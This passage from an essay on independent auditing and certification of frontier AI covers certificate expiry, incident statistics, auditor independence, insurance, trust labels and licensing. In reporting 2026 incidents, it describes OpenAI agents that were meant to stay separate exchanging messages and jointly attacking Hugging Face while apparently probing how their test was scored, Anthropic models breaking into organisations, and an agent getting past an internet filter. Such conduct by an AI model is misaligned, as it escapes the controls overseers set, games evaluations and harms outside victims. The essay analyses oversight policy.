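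Some of the technical problems have solutions. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by Google DeepMind and AVERI, an auditing research institute led by Miles Brundage, in which Google could not see the evaluator's test questions. Secret questions stop a company from training its model on the answers, although a model might still detect that it is being tested.

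### Keeping up with changes

UL's inspectors can check a kettle on the production line against the design on file, but an AI auditor may find that the system's design has changed since the previous week. Manheim and colleagues note that in less than a year ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and added image interpretation and image generation. If a developer makes a significant change once a month on average, at random times, the results of a quarterly test have only about a 5% chance of staying accurate for the whole quarter.

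A model can also become more dangerous when its developer changes nothing. In early 2023, outside programmers released AutoGPT, which connected copies of OpenAI's text-writing models into a system that could carry out plans with many steps. Similarly, a model that is of little use to a bioterrorist today could become more useful when somebody releases better software for designing proteins.

Brundage and colleagues respond that auditors should state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings should expire automatically when those assumptions fail. They suggest regular checks on things that change slowly, such as who makes safety decisions, and extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor things that change from day to day. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), an American campaign group, asks only that auditors name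 the version they examined.

Someone has to decide which changes to an AI system are big enough to end its certificate, which is harder than setting an expiry date. Developers have good reason to call most changes minor, since every new review costs money and may delay a release. They also control the records that monitoring software would read. An auditor would therefore need enough access to notice unreported changes, which is far more than most outside reviewers get now.

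The standard also has to change. Manheim and colleagues argue that writing fixed AI audit standards is harmful, because many inconsistent standards appear and quickly go out of date. They want a permanent board to keep revising them, as accounting has. Hoverboards support their point about delay, since UL published a standard for the whole machine only after many of the fires. But a standard that changes every few months makes it harder to compare this year's certificate with last year's.

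Internal use is a bigger problem for a mark granted at release. Unlike a kettle that is still being designed, an unfinished AI model can harm outsiders if its developer gives it tools and an internet connection. Several of the worst known incidents of 2026 happened during companies' own tests or training. A product certificate would have come too late to prevent them, so an auditor has to check how the company runs its models before release.

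### Noticing failures

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, OpenAI found on 20 July that the attackers were probably its own agents, which had been taking a test of their hacking ability. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test scored them.

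Other disclosures followed. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's, and the Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's in September.

| Incident | Who disclosed it first | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face in July** | Hugging Face, the victim | Three days after the attack ended, and four more for OpenAI to identify its agents |
| **Anthropic's models break into three organisations during badly configured tests** | Anthropic, on 30 July | More than three months for tests at the start of the period, if they were in early or mid-April |
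| **An OpenAI agent gets past an internet filter during training on 20 September** | OpenAI | Five days at most |

This record gives some support to voluntary checks, since the companies disclosed embarrassing incidents and OpenAI let outsiders investigate one of them. But OpenAI traced the July attack to its agents only after the victim had gone public, and the public did not learn of some of Anthropic's incidents for months. METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and measured an OpenAI model's abilities before these disclosures, but METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack only after it became public. Reviewing a risk report does not let anyone watch every test in progress, so this reflects the limits of such work more than a failure by METR.

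Hacking is also one of the easier failures to notice, because the victim has computer records and a reason to check them. Somebody who gets a model's help with a biological weapon will not report it. If an attack followed months later, investigators might struggle to establish which model had helped, or how much. Reporting rules can help with the failures that companies find. The Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that European reporting rules for serious incidents exist partly because companies know much more than regulators. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as reportable.

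A clean record can reassure people only if it is long enough. Suppose each use of a model has a chance *p* of causing a serious incident, and the uses are independent. As with an auditor's sample of invoices, the chance of *n* uses without an incident is

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest risk that is still consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence, set the formula equal to 5% and solve for *p*. The answer is approximately

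p = 3 / n

To show that the risk of an incident is below 1 in 10,000 uses, a developer needs 30,000 comparable uses without one. Even a risk that low may not be very reassuring for a model that many people use.

| Uses without an incident | Upper limit on the risk per use | Incidents the limit allows in 10 million daily uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 a day |
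| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 a day |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | About one every 100 days |

A popular model might reach 3 million uses within a day, but somebody has to notice every incident. If people notice only one in ten, the developer needs ten times as many clean uses for the same limit. The uses also have to be comparable. A million requests for recipes are little evidence of how a model handles requests for help with explosives, and a major update may mean starting the count again. Finally, the uses have to be independent. The 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test were sharing messages, so they provided far fewer than 1,200 separate pieces of evidence.

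Developers can rely on more than clean records. Airlines learn from near misses, which are much more common than crashes, and developers can learn from the Hugging Face attack in the same way. A company that investigates many small failures may learn how a large one would happen. This works well for failures that build up from smaller ones, but not for a catastrophe without visible precursors.

### Independence with very few clients

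Linda DeAngelo argued that a large auditor stays honest because helping one client cheat would put its business with all the others at risk. Frontier AI has too few companies for this to work. Suppose one auditor worked for all six companies that signed the White House Accord and valued each client equally. It would risk at most six clients' income to keep one client's, so the threat of losing them all would deter it only if the chance of exposure were above one in six. At the 5% chance used in the earlier example, it would need more than 20 such clients to be deterred.

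The auditor could also work for smaller AI companies or other industries. A large accounting firm would have much more to lose than a start-up, though that was not enough to keep Arthur Andersen honest. Many people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn that evaluators may own shares in a developer they used to work for, or hope to work for one later.

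Many of today's evaluators are non-profits, and some, like METR, refuse payment from developers for their evaluations, but they still need access to the developers' models. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that companies grant this access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents developers, says developers may bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Choosing the timing and depth is sensible for a company that wants to learn about its own model, but it leaves the company in charge of a check that is supposed to be independent.

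Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, reserve the term "third-party" for reviewers who have no contract with the company they review, and call reviewers with a contract second-party. An audit publicly announced as "third-party" could easily be second-party by this definition. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California lawmaker, raised the same concern about evaluators' contracts in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

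A company's control over its staff, like its control over documents, can affect what outside evaluators learn. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had been dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but evaluators will learn less from employees who think they could be fired for answering honestly.

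Companies and evaluators also need to agree in advance on who decides what to publish. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion article in the Financial Express, reports that Amodei wants evaluators to publish their main findings without the company's editorial control, and that OpenAI also supports editorial independence. It suggests that an independent security expert could decide which dangerous details to remove, while the published version would still record the evaluator's conclusion and any major disagreement. That would protect secrets without letting the company suppress a finding because it dislikes the wording.

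Evaluators' funding is easier to deal with than their access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. Such a body could copy parts of the Gujarat experiment by paying a fixed fee and having a second team repeat some of the tests. Copying the experiment's random assignment would be harder if only two or three teams could do the work. The European think tank interface proposed encouraging new evaluators by having the EU require outside assessment unless a developer had searched for four weeks and found nobody qualified. This rule gives people a reason to enter the business, but developers could easily qualify for the exemption while there are few evaluators.

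Accreditation could at least exclude incompetent evaluators. But the 15 professionals and experts whom Groves and colleagues interviewed disagreed about who should run it, and Groves and colleagues warn that it is no "silver bullet". Even long-established inspectors can miss serious problems. Koivula and Tlaie present Germany's TÜV organisations as a model. More than 20 entrepreneurs founded the first one after a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865. The TÜV tradition has probably prevented many accidents, but a TÜV company still failed to detect the fraudulent breast implants.

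Independent evaluation of frontier AI looks achievable, but voluntary contracts alone are unlikely to provide it. An evaluator needs an income and a right of access that the developer cannot take away after an unfavourable report.

### Rewarding companies that pass

Fire insurers made UL's mark valuable because they paid for fire damage. A Fortune article (2026) supporting independent verification says that insurers lack a trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, and that audits could provide one. In 2025, some insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle such requests quickly, because developers and their customers have less reason to buy AI cover if they are unsure whether their existing policies include it.

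But AI losses may be much harder to insure than fires. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, so it expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, as most house fires are, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If instead all 1,000 businesses use the same AI model and a single fault would hit them all at once, the insurer pays the same on average, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. An audit might make the fault less likely, but if the fault occurred, the insurer would still have to pay all 1,000 claims at once.

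The largest disasters could also bankrupt any insurer, and an insurer whose policy has a $100 million limit has no reason to worry about damage beyond that. Insurance therefore seems better suited to an AI agent that might issue wrong refunds than to a model that might help start a pandemic. Insurers could find a certificate such as AIUC-1 useful even if they learned little from it about the worst risks.

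Business customers are more promising, since they can refuse to buy. They already ask software suppliers for security reports, and Groves and colleagues see procurement as a way to spread AI audits. But a hospital cares mainly about whether a model gives accurate answers and protects patients' records, and may never ask how the developer guards against the model's use in making biological weapons.

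Governments have broader interests and buy a lot of AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits in their contracts, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. A defence ministry that depended on one developer's model might hesitate to drop it after a bad audit, so a threat to drop it would be more credible if the ministry could switch to a competitor.

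A legal requirement does not guarantee useful audits either. A 2021 New York City law requires employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audit reports from only 18. Employers largely decided for themselves whether the law covered their tools, and many of the others may not have used a covered tool, so the missing reports were not evidence of lawbreaking. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites this law as one that seems too narrow to have changed what employers do.

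A scandal could also destroy the value of a certificate for every company that holds it. After the Chinese milk scandal, foreign buyers avoided even dairies that had passed the government's tests. That risk gives careful AI companies a reason to want strict checks on their competitors, and perhaps to share the cost of those checks.

### What people would make of an AI mark

Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The labels increased survey respondents' trust in the systems and their willingness to use them, particularly where the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about the AI's performance.

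*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski et al., 2024) found weaker effects. Seals generally did not change how much participants trusted an AI system, but trust rose among people who trusted the organisation that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, although they understood these seals least. An unknown certifier may therefore get little attention at first, and a famous one could lead people to rely on a check they don't understand.

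Neither study tested whether labels led people to choose better AI systems. Researchers could test this by labelling good and bad systems after either strict or lax checks, then seeing which people chose the good ones. Even a popular label would be dangerous if it raised trust as much after lax checks as after strict ones.

In a spring 2026 poll by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, about three quarters of Californians said government should require tests of advanced AI models, according to Jefferson Public Radio. This demand gives politicians a reason to act, but it doesn't show that people would understand the results. Most people cannot describe a financial audit, even after more than a century of them, and many would probably take "independently audited" on a chatbot to mean that it is safe.

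The public might not need to understand the details if better-informed people acted on them. Insurers, shops and building inspectors know what UL tests in a kettle, even though few other Americans do. So far, fewer people play that role for AI. If a mark gave the version, the date and the risks tested, a business customer or a journalist could at least ask whether it still applied. For most users, a warning when a certificate expires or a company fails would probably be more useful than a longer label.

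### Private audits, self-policing or licences

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors under a public supervisor. They argue that governments alone lack the expertise and speed to check frontier AI, and that companies should not assess their own work. This arrangement is the best response to the problems of access and independence, because the supervisor could inspect the auditors and bar bad ones. It still needs tests that work and a supervisor that politicians cannot easily weaken.

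Many people who argue for audits would earn money from them. Avani Desai's firm sells AI assurance. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another technology auditor, says that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper competitors. That is true, and it matches what happened to strict privacy seals. But auditors also gain when the law requires more audits, even if those audits prevent little harm. So their evidence about bad audits deserves more weight than their assurances that more audits would make AI safe.

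The Center for Democracy and Technology supports outside assessment but worries that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A company could use a narrow audit as a defence in court, or help to write rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that a paper Bogen co-wrote calls such rules "regulatory moats" and warns that audits aimed at catastrophes may overlook harm to civil rights. Bogen thinks outside testers cannot change what companies do unless other tools back them up. The Hugging Face attack supports her view, since a better report alone would not have contained the agents without somebody able to stop the test.

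President Trump prefers to leave the companies in charge and has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". A serious argument for this is that developers know their systems best and can stop a training run within minutes, whereas a regulator may need weeks to understand what happened. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training and other work that let its most capable models use tools. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that if government had to approve every release, officials could expand that power or use it for political ends.

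Self-policing works best when a company suffers from its own mistakes. An AI developer would suffer from a public scandal, but if its mistakes led to a pandemic or a large attack on power stations, most of the harm would fall on others. It also has to worry that a less careful competitor will release a model first. Even a developer that wants to be careful may therefore take more risk than the public would accept.

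Supporters of compulsory licensing would require a company to show that a dangerous model's risks are acceptable before releasing it. Tech Policy Press compares this to medicines, which companies must test in clinical trials under government rules. The best argument for licensing is that certificates mainly help people choose what to buy. A diner can use a hygiene rating to avoid a dirty restaurant, but choosing a certified chatbot doesn't protect anyone from a pandemic caused with the help of an uncertified model. That risk remains even if nine developers volunteer for checks and only a tenth refuses.

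A licensing authority would face the same unreliable tests as a private auditor. If nobody can show whether a model is safe, a company can still release it without a mark under voluntary certification, whereas strict licensing would make the company wait. That wait could prevent a catastrophe, but it could also delay useful medical research for years.

If the government reviews models against secret thresholds, a developer cannot predict what will fail, and the public cannot tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a June 2026 US order for a framework under which developers would give officials access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The White House said it would keep the framework secret. De Mooy accepts that it is reasonable to review models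 before release, but wants published thresholds, fixed deadlines and clear outcomes. The government already publishes such thresholds for exports of encryption software and computer chips, while keeping some of its own tests secret.
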